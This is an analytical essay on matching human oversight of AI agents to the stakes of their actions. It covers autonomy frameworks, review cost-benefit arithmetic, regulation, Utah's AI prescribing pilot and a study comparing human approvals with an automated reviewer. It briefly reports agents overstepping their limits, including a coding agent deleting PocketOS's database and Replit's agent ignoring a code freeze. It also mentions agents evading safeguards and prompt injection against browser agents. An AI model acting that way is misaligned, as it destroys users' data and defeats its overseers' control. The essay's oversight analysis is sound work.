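Some capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks depend on whether a model can complete a task autonomously, such as earning its own revenue. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 5 agent that earns money by itself would cross such a threshold, while a level 4 agent might stay below it, and so look safer, because it stops to ask for permission. If a user can restart the level 4 agent with one click, the two agents are about equally risky.

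This applies most clearly when the user wants the dangerous result, because that user will always click to approve. In an accident, the person approving does not want the harm and may refuse, but only if they recognise the error.

In an illustrative case, an agent performs 1,000 actions, and 2 percent of them are harmful errors that cost $1,000 each if nobody stops them. With no approvals, the expected loss is $20,000. If a user must approve every action but stops only one error in 20, the expected loss is $19,000. If the user stops nine in ten, it is $2,000. The agent has the same level of autonomy in both cases with a user, because the approval step is the same. How often people notice errors in practice is a separate empirical question.

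### Capability as a cap on permission

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil that rates what a system can do and what it is allowed to do on separate scales. The company already reviewed AI projects using risk questionnaires and trained advisers, but it had no agreed way to decide how independently an agent should act.

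| Level | What the system can do (C) | What the company lets it do (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called, such as recognising a pattern | Carry out single tasks when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Advise, while people take every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a defined task | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse the action or some other mitigation |
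| 4 | Work out how to reach a goal and complete open-ended work | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody supervising each step |
| 5 | Monitor itself, adapt and run whole operations | Make decisions under policies that people set beforehand |

Reviewers first assign a C rating. They rate the system as a whole because several simple agents can do more together than any of them can alone. The rating caps the A level, so a C3 system can go no higher than A3. The reviewers then decide whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the system's actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower level. At A1 a person is in full control, which is enough for most applications. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

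Reversibility matters most at A3, the lowest level at which agents act on their own. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that saves changes to a version-controlled repository, where people can restore the earlier version, with an agent that sends a chemical process commands that people can't undo. They expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3.

The cap itself does little for safety because the C levels describe how complicated a job the system can manage, not how often it makes errors. A C4 system that makes a harmful error in one action in ten has the same cap as one that errs once in 10,000, so the risk review has to account for the difference. Simple systems can also be safe to leave alone. A thermostat would probably rate C1, yet nobody wants to approve its decisions, and Feng and colleagues accept that an agent of modest ability can work autonomously on simple, well-defined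 tasks.

### Two systems at ExxonMobil

Zheng and colleagues apply the framework to two systems that the company uses, and both run one level below their cap.

One system finds and repairs gaps in a data platform that includes live readings from drilling sensors. A supervising agent passes requests to four specialised agents. When an engineer asks the system to fix gaps, one agent locates a gap, another reads the logs to find the cause, and a job then reloads the missing data. Each of these agents rates C3, but the system rates C4 because together they pursue a goal through several stages.

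The company runs it at A3. A person monitors the results and approves consequential actions, because an unsupervised reload could corrupt other data, waste computing power or introduce unnoticed errors. Zheng and colleagues consider A3 safe enough because staff can check the output against the original data and reverse the repairs, and because each agent's chain of reasoning is only three or four steps long. The software also limits how many times an agent can repeat a step and permanently records what the agents do.

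The possibility of unnoticed errors weakens the argument from reversibility a little, because people can undo a bad repair only after somebody finds it, and by then other systems may have used the data. The independent check against the original data is therefore probably more valuable than the ability to reverse a job.

The other system advises engineers in oil and gas fields, who have to review about 20,000 field reports a year. It searches databases and operating procedures, reads engineering drawings, looks for signs of equipment failure and calculates the size of equipment a well needs. Its rating is C3 because it sends each question to a suitable specialist agent and doesn't plan how to reach an open-ended goal.

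The company restricts it to A2, where it gives advice and people make the decisions. There is no outside record to check its conclusions against, and many of them require an engineer's judgement. Mistakes are also hard to undo, since a wrong sizing decision can't be reversed once the equipment is down the well. Zheng and colleagues argue that an error at A2 is only a flawed recommendation, which a human reviewer can catch.

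That decision is reasonable, but it may protect less than it seems to. If an engineer accepts the flawed recommendation, the wrong equipment goes down the well and the loss L is the same as if the system had ordered it. The protection therefore depends entirely on q. The company chose A2 partly because the system's conclusions are hard to verify, which also makes them hard for the engineer to check. Automatic checks on the system's calculations help, at least where the question has a calculable answer.

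The PocketOS incident shows another gap in this framework, which would arguably let a coding agent work at A3 without approval for each command if backups made its actions reversible. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could delete the backups too. An action is reversible only if the agent lacks permission to destroy whatever would reverse it, so reviewers have to check permissions before they settle the level.

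### Including the cost of supervision

Zheng and colleagues' procedure lowers autonomy until the risk is acceptable, but supervision costs money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends choosing the level of autonomy for each class of task that balances expected harm against the cost of review.

The table uses illustrative numbers for an agent that takes 1,000 actions, 20 of which are harmful errors. Requiring human approval for every action costs $5,000 in staff time and catches 18 errors. Requiring it for only the most sensitive tenth of actions costs $500 and catches 12. Each total is the cost of review plus the expected loss from the remaining errors.

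| Loss per missed error | Approve everything | Approve the sensitive tenth | Approve nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5,020 | $580 | $200 |
| $100 | $5,200 | $1,300 | $2,000 |
| $1,000 | $7,000 | $8,500 | $20,000 |

The cheapest arrangement differs in every row, although the agent's capability and error rate stay the same. A company that gave the agent one level of autonomy for all its work would either overpay for review or accept avoidable losses.

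### More than one scale

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) also doubt that a single scale is enough. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, they grade agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is, so it covers both permissions and stakes.

The example profiles show why the second scale, efficacy, is useful. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, scores 3 for autonomy, as does Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, when it can use tools. A rule based only on autonomy would treat them alike. But AlphaGo scores 1 for efficacy, because it can affect only a game, while Claude scores 3. A Waymo driverless car scores 4 on both scales.

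Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose stronger oversight as autonomy rises. Periodic review may be enough for an agent at level 1, while one at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. Efficacy indicates how demanding the safety measures should be. Goal complexity affects how people can check the work. A reviewer can compare a summary with one a person wrote, but has no such benchmark for a long plan full of trade-offs. Generality helps determine whether rules for one industry are enough.

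The efficacy scale fits software agents badly. It divides environments into simulated ones, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, where the agent affects the outside world only through people. An agent that deletes a live database does real damage without touching a physical object or acting through a person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe Claude as working mainly in a mediated environment, with some power to act directly through software. They present the scale as a starting point and suggest it may need further dimensions, such as reversibility.

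Their autonomy scale has the same weakness as the assisted evaluation. It grades agents by the tasks they *can* perform independently, so a capable agent could score highly even if its owner makes it ask permission for everything. The separate A and C ratings at ExxonMobil avoid this problem.

### A ceiling on autonomy

All of these schemes have a top level, and some researchers think nobody should build systems that reach it. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* for what amounts to a ceiling on autonomy, and allow semi-autonomous systems below it.

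These frameworks rank agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output does not affect what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths, selects tools, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run new code "beyond predefined constraints".

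"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" considers how more autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow with autonomy, such as how much an agent can help. But inaccuracy becomes more dangerous, because an early mistake can spread through later steps. Individually harmless actions may combine to cause harm, and an agent that writes its own code might create a process that gets around a safeguard. The paper finds many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit.

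Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake. The incident is a strong argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it is much weaker evidence about agents that book travel or write software, where an error does far less harm and human review may be a greater burden than the errors it prevents.

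Mitchell and colleagues also answer people who favour full autonomy. Some say it would help us understand human intelligence or compensate for human error. Others expect artificial general intelligence to solve problems such as climate change and hunger, and assume it would have to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system if anyone builds it. They don't say how much less useful that control would make the system, which is presumably what supporters of full autonomy care about.

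A ceiling on autonomy is better justified in one respect than a ceiling on capability. If the system, its work and its access stay the same, removing a check cannot reduce the number of errors that get through, unless the checkers were introducing errors themselves. So risk should mostly rise with autonomy, whereas it rises and then falls with capability, which makes a capability ceiling hard to place.

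But the ceiling is the same whatever the stakes. An agent that writes and runs code in a sealed environment can do little harm, however much autonomy it has there. Feng and colleagues would consider level 5 autonomy in that setting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call full autonomy undesirable except in systems whose effects are wholly contained and whose capabilities are limited and robustly aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues' wording about constraints may also allow such an agent, depending on whether the sealed environment counts as a constraint on the code.

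The definition would be hard to write into law. If writing and running new code is enough to make an agent fully autonomous, the proposal would prohibit ordinary coding agents, which include some of the most popular AI products. If any enforced limit takes an agent out of the category, a developer could comply by adding a trivial one. Replit's agent wrote and ran code while nothing enforced Lemkin's freeze, so Mitchell and colleagues might well count it as fully autonomous. It would fall below level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale because Lemkin was giving it instructions throughout.

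### Evidence on accidents

None of these works shows that using autonomy levels reduces accidents. Mitchell and colleagues argue from earlier research and from how companies market their products, and Feng and colleagues' certificates remain a proposal. Zheng and colleagues say their two deployments show that the framework manages risk effectively, but they report no error or accident rates from before or after the company adopted it, and they leave evaluation to future work. The deployments do show that reviewers can use the framework to reach a decision and explain it.

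Public information on products doesn't supply the missing evidence. Staufer and colleagues found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents. Documented security incidents were concentrated in browser agents, which are among the most autonomous, but autonomy may not be the reason. In those incidents, attackers hid instructions in material that an agent reads, and browser agents read many untrusted web pages. The index also has no figures for how much people use each product, so it can't be used to compare incident rates.

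Some evidence supports individual parts of the schemes. In the trials by Qu and colleagues, the coding product that stops to ask before continuing had low rates of overreach, though the products differed in other ways. Graduated licensing has reduced crashes among young drivers, which is encouraging for granting freedom in stages, but police enforce driving licence rules with penalties, and none of these schemes has an equivalent yet.

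ExxonMobil is well placed to produce better evidence. Zheng and colleagues note that the data-repair system could run at either A2 or A3 without a new capability rating. The company could randomly assign similar repair jobs to the two levels and compare how many faulty repairs got through, what they cost to fix, and how much staff time each level took.

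## How can oversight be matched to what an action puts at stake?

An organisation can match oversight to stakes by reviewing an action only when the review would, on average, prevent more loss than it costs. This rule works for losses people can absorb. When a loss would be permanent or ruinous, the average is a poor guide, and organisations often forbid the action altogether.

### What makes an action high-stakes

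The stakes of an action depend on the size of the loss from one error and on the number of people affected, since small losses add up. For example, if an agent overcharges 2,000 customers by $50 each, the total is $100,000, although no customer loses much.

An error does less harm if somebody can reverse it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to move, with one that emails people outside the organisation. Some actions are hard to reverse because of their consequences. An agent that enters into a contract may change only one record in a database, but restoring that record doesn't remove the obligation.

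The ability to reverse an action helps little unless people have time to do it. If staff notice the overcharging soon enough to refund 90 percent of the money, the loss falls to $10,000. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads to orders that are far too large or too small. Correcting the figure costs almost nothing before the order goes out, but a day later the company may have a warehouse full of goods.

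All four factors affect L, the loss per missed error. The same agent can send a meeting invitation and a large payment within a minute, so an organisation has to judge L separately for each action.

### When a review pays for itself

Without a review, one action has an expected loss of p × L. A review that catches a share q of harmful errors cuts this to p × (1 − q) × L, so it saves p × L × q. The review is worthwhile when

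p × L × q > cost of the review

Suppose 1 percent of an agent's actions are harmful errors, a reviewer catches half of them, and each review costs $5. If an error would cost $10,000, a review avoids $50 of expected loss, ten times its cost, but if an error would cost $100, it avoids only 50 cents. Reviews save more than they cost only when an error would cost more than $1,000.

The same rule can compare different kinds of check. The figures in this table are also illustrative, and the error rate is still 1 percent.

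| Check | Cost | Errors it catches | Smallest loss that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check before the action | $0.01 | 10% | $10 |
| One reviewer before the action | $5 | 50% | $1,000 |
| A second reviewer as well | $5 more | Half of those the first missed | $2,000 |
| One reviewer afterwards, while people can still reverse 80% of the loss | $5 | 50% | $1,250 |

Reviewing actions afterwards saves less per error, but it doesn't delay the good ones, and a reviewer can check actions in batches. The figure for the second reviewer is probably optimistic, because an error subtle enough to get past one person may well get past another.

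The cost of a review should include the value of good actions that reviewers block by mistake. If 2 percent of reviews block a good action worth $100, the full cost of a $5 review is about $7, and the break-even loss rises to about $1,400.

A more reliable agent needs less review under this rule. If the error rate falls to 0.1 percent, the break-even loss for one reviewer rises from $1,000 to $10,000. The need for review falls only if people don't respond by giving the agent tasks where an error could cause a larger loss.

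Few organisations know p or q for each type of action, but a rough version of the rule may still bring most of the benefit, because L can differ by a factor of thousands between two actions of the same agent.

Dayos, a business software company based in Singapore, varies human oversight of the AI agent that handles its internal IT requests, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, need no engineer; the requester confirms the agent's solution, and a reviewer audits a selection biweekly. For another 30 percent, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, which include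 production deployments and security changes.

Dayos also puts access requests in its lowest tier because it considers every action there reversible. The company can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but it can't retrieve what somebody copied before the next audit. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence costs but doesn't report error rates, so it doesn't show whether Dayos assigned actions to the right tiers.

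### Losses that an average hides

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as the EU AI Act does. If we multiply the two, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $1,000.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that every action of a certain kind carries this risk and earns $600. A $5 review that catches half the errors saves an average of $500 per action, so it easily passes the test. The remaining expected loss is $500, which leaves the company an average of $95 ahead on each action. But over a million such actions, the chance of at least one billion-dollar loss is about 39 percent.

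A company that can't pay $1 billion goes bankrupt, and the people it harmed go without most of their compensation. Some losses, such as deaths, can't be made up for with money. The calculation also relies on a probability that nobody can check in advance. If the true chance of an error is one in 100,000, the expected loss after review is $5,000 per action, and a few hundred trial runs would almost certainly look the same at that error rate as at the assumed one.

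Prohibiting the action reduces N to zero, so nobody has to estimate p. Dayos does this for the riskiest tenth of its requests. IMDA similarly advises organisations to keep the standard version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal-assistant agent, out of mission-critical systems. A ban needs software to enforce it, so IMDA prefers access controls that stop an agent from calling a tool over prompts that tell it not to. Lemkin's code freeze relied on prompts of this kind.

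A ban rules out even the work an agent would have done better than a person, and engineers make mistakes in production deployments too. Dayos plans to reconsider some of its bans as safeguards improve.

Deciding which losses to rule out means judging which risks are acceptable, which Gipiškis and colleagues describe as partly a technical judgement and partly a moral one. They think a developer's engineers and managers shouldn't make the moral judgement alone. In older industries, an engineer can often look up an approved limit in a technical standard, but general-purpose AI has no such limits yet.

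### Scoring a whole agent

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* turns judgements about stakes into a score for a whole agent. A company rates the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve features.

| Feature | Score of 1 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person takes part in every action | No real-time oversight |
| Decision scope | A single task | The whole organisation |
| Temporal coupling | Separate actions | Continuous feedback loops |
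| Action authority | Reads or advises | Executes transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Outside or cross-domain systems |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | The whole organisation or the public |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | People can undo everything | Irreversible or cascading effects |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents |
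| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or highly valuable data |
| Aggregation risk | Doesn't combine data | Combines data across sessions or infers new facts |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or outside routes |

An agent goes into Tier 3, the highest, if it scores 3 on anything or has full autonomy (level 5). Otherwise, a single 2 puts it in Tier 2. Agents that score 1 on everything go into Tier 1, although those with a middling autonomy level may move up. The published rules also use an average score of 1.5 as a boundary, but the average never changes the result, because an agent with all 1s averages 1 and a single 2 is already enough for Tier 2.

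Tier 1 calls for documentation, audit logs and basic human involvement. Tier 2 adds measures such as limits on the model's behaviour, an off switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 adds outside validation, continuous monitoring and reporting to regulators, and may require the board's approval before deployment. A system of several agents falls under the highest tier that applies to any of them.

One high score is decisive because several harmless features shouldn't cancel out a dangerous one. For example, a poor memory doesn't make an agent safer if it can make irreversible payments. ARC's creators accept that this approach may seem too strict, but they expect that flagging dangers early will help products last.

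The tiers do little to separate one kind of agent from another. ARC's creators tried the scheme on seven typical profiles, one for each kind of agent, and scored them themselves. None of the seven landed in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code as a programmer types went into Tier 2, because it remembers the session and may see internal code. Four went into Tier 3, which puts a question-answering tool that handles regulated data in the same tier as surgical robots. The tool was placed there only because its data is sensitive, which reflects the risk of leaks more than the risk of accidents.

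One profile also seems to conflict with the rubric. Agents that make purchases and payments scored 1 for action authority, yet the rubric gives 3 to an agent with full authority to execute transactions. A score of 3 would move them from Tier 2 to Tier 3. If even the paper's own score is so hard to reconcile with the rubric, companies using the scheme will probably disagree about theirs. The paper lists subjective scoring among its limitations.

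ARC has not been field-tested yet, and it doesn't account for the agent's error rate or the cost of review. It works better as a checklist for finding dangerous features than as a way to decide which actions need approval. Under an extension for coding agents, any agent with access to production systems is expected to fall in Tier 3, as Replit's agent would have.

### When one system does many jobs

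Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, object to fixed categories of this kind. The same language model may summarise an article and then help a doctor make a clinical decision. If a hospital puts the model in a high tier, staff waste time checking summaries, but if it puts the model in a low tier, nobody checks the clinical advice properly.

A system can also change category without anyone noticing. Engin and Hand describe a diagnostic tool that a hospital introduces to give advice. Doctors come to trust it and rarely override it, so in practice the tool makes the decisions, but the rules for accountability are still based on the doctors making them.

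Engin and Hand propose that organisations keep measuring three things: who actually makes the decisions, how independently the system works, and who is responsible for the results. A hospital could track how often doctors override a diagnostic tool and tighten oversight when the rate drops below a chosen level. An important boundary, in their view, is the point where people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples.

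The main weakness of this proposal is measurement. A low override rate is as ambiguous as a low rate of human intervention in an agent's work. Engin and Hand acknowledge that there is no standard way to place systems on these scales, and that changing rules too often creates confusion. They want to keep categories, including those in the EU AI Act, and adjust oversight within them.

Attaching the review to the action handles the switching problem fairly well. When Dayos's agent resets a password and then diagnoses a failed connection, each request gets its own level of review. This approach does less to address the gradual shift in authority, because software can block a payment until someone approves it but can't easily detect whether a doctor has thought about the advice on the screen.

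### Europe's law and Singapore's guidance

Under the EU AI Act, whether a system needs human oversight depends on what it is used for. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in operation, with measures proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, according to the European Commission's summary, *Article 14*. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses.

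These Article 14 duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those that screen job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery.

The high-risk list covers a system that ranks job applicants, even though each ranking is only a recommendation, but it would probably not cover an agent that manages an ordinary company's database, however much damage its mistakes cause. That is reasonable for a law that also protects fundamental rights, but it means the list addresses only part of accident risk.

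How a regulator would check compliance is also unsettled. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that test whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and a trained person to press it, but estimating q requires an experiment. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has a guideline that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

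EU law bans a few uses of AI outright. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, two new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, covering AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. These bans concern misuse, not accidents, but like Dayos's ban on security changes, they apply no matter how much review the use receives.

Singapore has instead written guidance specifically for agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the first version in January, and IMDA expanded the framework in May after more than 60 companies commented.

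IMDA recommends giving each agent only the tools and data it needs for its task, preferably for a limited time. Each agent should have its own identity, so that the organisation can trace what it did and who is responsible for it. As a rule of thumb, people shouldn't be able to give an agent permissions they don't have themselves. The drug company MSD goes further with agents built into other companies' software, and by default prevents them from acting outside that software.

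On autonomy, IMDA suggests fixed procedures for routine work, so that the agent doesn't choose every step itself. People should approve high-stakes and irreversible actions, and unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. At Bank of Singapore, agents draft memos on where customers' wealth comes from, but they can't start a task themselves, and people check the figures and approve the result.

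IMDA accepts that people can't continuously watch every agent once an organisation has many of them, and it leaves each organisation to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. That approach is practical when the organisation would bear the loss, but harder to justify when customers or the public would bear it, for the reason Guest and colleagues gave about developers who bear only part of the harm.

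### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot program in Utah combines a limit on stakes with review that loosens in stages. In October 2026 the state began letting an app from the start-up Nolla Health prescribe acne medicine. Patients answer questions about their health and photograph their faces, and the software scores the acne and chooses a treatment. Utah normally requires a licensed prescriber but agreed not to enforce that rule against this service for twelve months.

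Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions starts by limiting the stakes. Nolla's app can choose from only eight creams and other topical drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Nolla's chief executive says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that the pilot covers only adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes oral drugs, pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems. Nolla must also report any adverse event to the state within 24 hours.

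| Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, after the software has issued it |
| From the 501st | A sample of at least 10 percent |

For the last stage, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a weekly sample, but HealthDay describes a monthly one.

Nolla needs the state's approval for each step, even after it has reached 100 patients. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) gives two conditions. The software's prescriptions must match the physicians' decisions in at least 95 percent of cases, and the software must catch every "hard stop", a case in which the patient doesn't qualify for the drug and a physician has to take over.

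The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the software's outputs. This gives the company a reason to care about q that a review schedule alone would not provide.

For ordinary side effects, the review rule supports loosening the checks. Suppose that 5 percent of prescriptions cause an avoidable rash that costs the patient $50, and that a $5 physician review would prevent half of these rashes. Each review would save $1.25 on average, which is less than it costs. A single review would also use up the app's entire monthly fee of $4.99.

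If a missed exclusion would cost $200,000 and happens once in 10,000 patients, the same $5 review saves an average of $10 per patient, so it is worthwhile. If it happens once in 100,000 patients, the review saves only $1, which is less than it costs. The right amount of oversight therefore depends on how rare the worst errors are.

### What 100 or 500 cases can rule out

If a serious error occurs with probability p in each case, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)^n.

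| True rate of serious errors | Chance of none in 100 cases | Chance of none in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

If n cases contain no errors, we can rule out an error rate above about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. So 100 error-free cases rule out rates above 3 percent, and 500 rule out rates above 0.6 percent. If the service later grew to 100,000 patients, a rate of 0.6 percent would mean 600 serious errors. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 error-free cases. The pilot therefore can't show whether missed exclusions are common enough to make a review worthwhile.

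Utah's earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions, has longer stages. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Finding no errors in all 1,250 would rule out error rates above about 0.24 percent, which is a better limit but still far above one in 10,000.

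Nolla has other evidence. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, its chief medical adviser refers to more than 10,000 cases tested beforehand. If none of these had contained a serious error, they would rule out serious error rates above 0.03 percent. But NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* gives the company's figure for its internal tests as agreement with doctors in more than 96 percent of cases. That figure doesn't show how serious the disagreements were.

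The requirement for 95 percent agreement has the same problem. It counts a slightly stronger cream and a dangerous one as equal disagreements. Software that falls short of the requirement can also pass by chance in a small sample. If it disagrees with physicians 8 percent of the time in the long run, it has about an 18 percent chance of matching them in at least 95 of the first 100 cases.

The ban on missing a hard stop targets the errors that matter most, but few patients will test it. If one patient in 20 has a hard stop (another invented figure), the first 100 patients will include about five. Software that catches all five could still be missing up to 45 percent of hard stops. After 500 patients and 25 hard stops without a miss, that upper limit falls to about 11 percent. Nolla could learn much more, without waiting for rare patients, by adding test cases with known exclusions.

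Physicians also see cases that the software flags. TechTarget reports that in the renewal pilot, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a physician. These referrals put physicians' time where it is most useful, provided the software correctly flags the cases it cannot handle. If it misses an exclusion, the renewal goes to the pharmacy without a physician's review once the first stage is over.

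After the 500th patient, sampling does little to stop errors, because up to 90 percent of prescriptions get no review and physicians see the rest only after the software has sent them out. The sample is more useful for measuring the error rate. With 30,000 patients, a 10 percent sample contains 3,000 cases, and if none has an error, that is enough to rule out error rates above 0.1 percent.

All of these limits hold only if physicians notice every serious error in the cases they review. If they notice only half, 500 cases in which they find no serious error rule out rates above 1.2 percent rather than 0.6 percent.

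## Does human approval of risky actions prevent accidents?

Human approval prevents some accidents, but people who get many requests tend to approve dangerous ones too. In a large experiment with a coding agent, people stopped about one in seven dangerous commands, while an automated reviewer stopped about nine in ten. How many people catch seems to depend heavily on how many requests they see and how clearly each request describes what will happen.

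### The approval experiment

Claude Code used to ask its users for permission before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change partly with an experiment that compared this automated reviewer with people.

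A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text on the screen changed.

The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 percent), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89 percent). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands both stopped, only the testers stopped, only auto mode stopped, and neither stopped.

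| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both a tester and auto mode, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers caught about 5 percent of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 13.6 percent of all the commands, so the ones it missed were probably harder for people to catch too. The testers were also answering every other prompt in the session, and someone who saw only a few selected actions might do better.

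People caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so a careless click could not damage anything they cared about. That may have made them less careful than developers usually are, though knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The 13.6 percent is therefore a poor estimate of the catch rate in any particular workplace.

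Anthropic also makes the product that won. Its account of the experiment doesn't include how many safe commands each side blocked, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100 percent. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But Willison points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have run, and would prefer to keep agents away from data and tools that can cause harm.

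### What users do with permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so this figure doesn't by itself show that users are careless, and neither does a low rate of intervention.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does, so the gap in rejection rates doesn't measure attention alone. But it suggests that people will push back when asked about the direction of the work. Approval prompts are also only one opportunity to do so. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers also set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the results.

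A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. If harmful errors were spread evenly across sessions, and prompts caught 13.6 percent of those in sessions with checks on, prompts would catch 10.2 percent of harmful errors across all sessions.

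Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Harm rated at least 7 out of 10, such as deleting rows from a production database, counted as serious. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode.

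These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each contained serious harm. If the safety system flagged all 63 along with other sessions, for a total of 1,000 in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though the two modes were equally risky. This could happen if, for example, the system were more likely to flag attempts that auto mode blocked.

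Users also chose their mode. Those who kept manual approval may have been working on more sensitive systems, which would make auto mode look better than it is, or they may have been more careful people, which would make it look worse. The comparison is consistent with the experiment's results, but only randomly assigning real users to a mode could show how much of the gap comes from the reviewer.

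### Why people approve the wrong things

A permission prompt often shows a command without showing what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python set-up script, which looks routine even though the script could contain anything. The paper examined 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems).

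Developers who review a coding agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. The difference was too small to be statistically reliable. A deleted database table or a leaked password may leave no trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code cannot replace reviewing the action.

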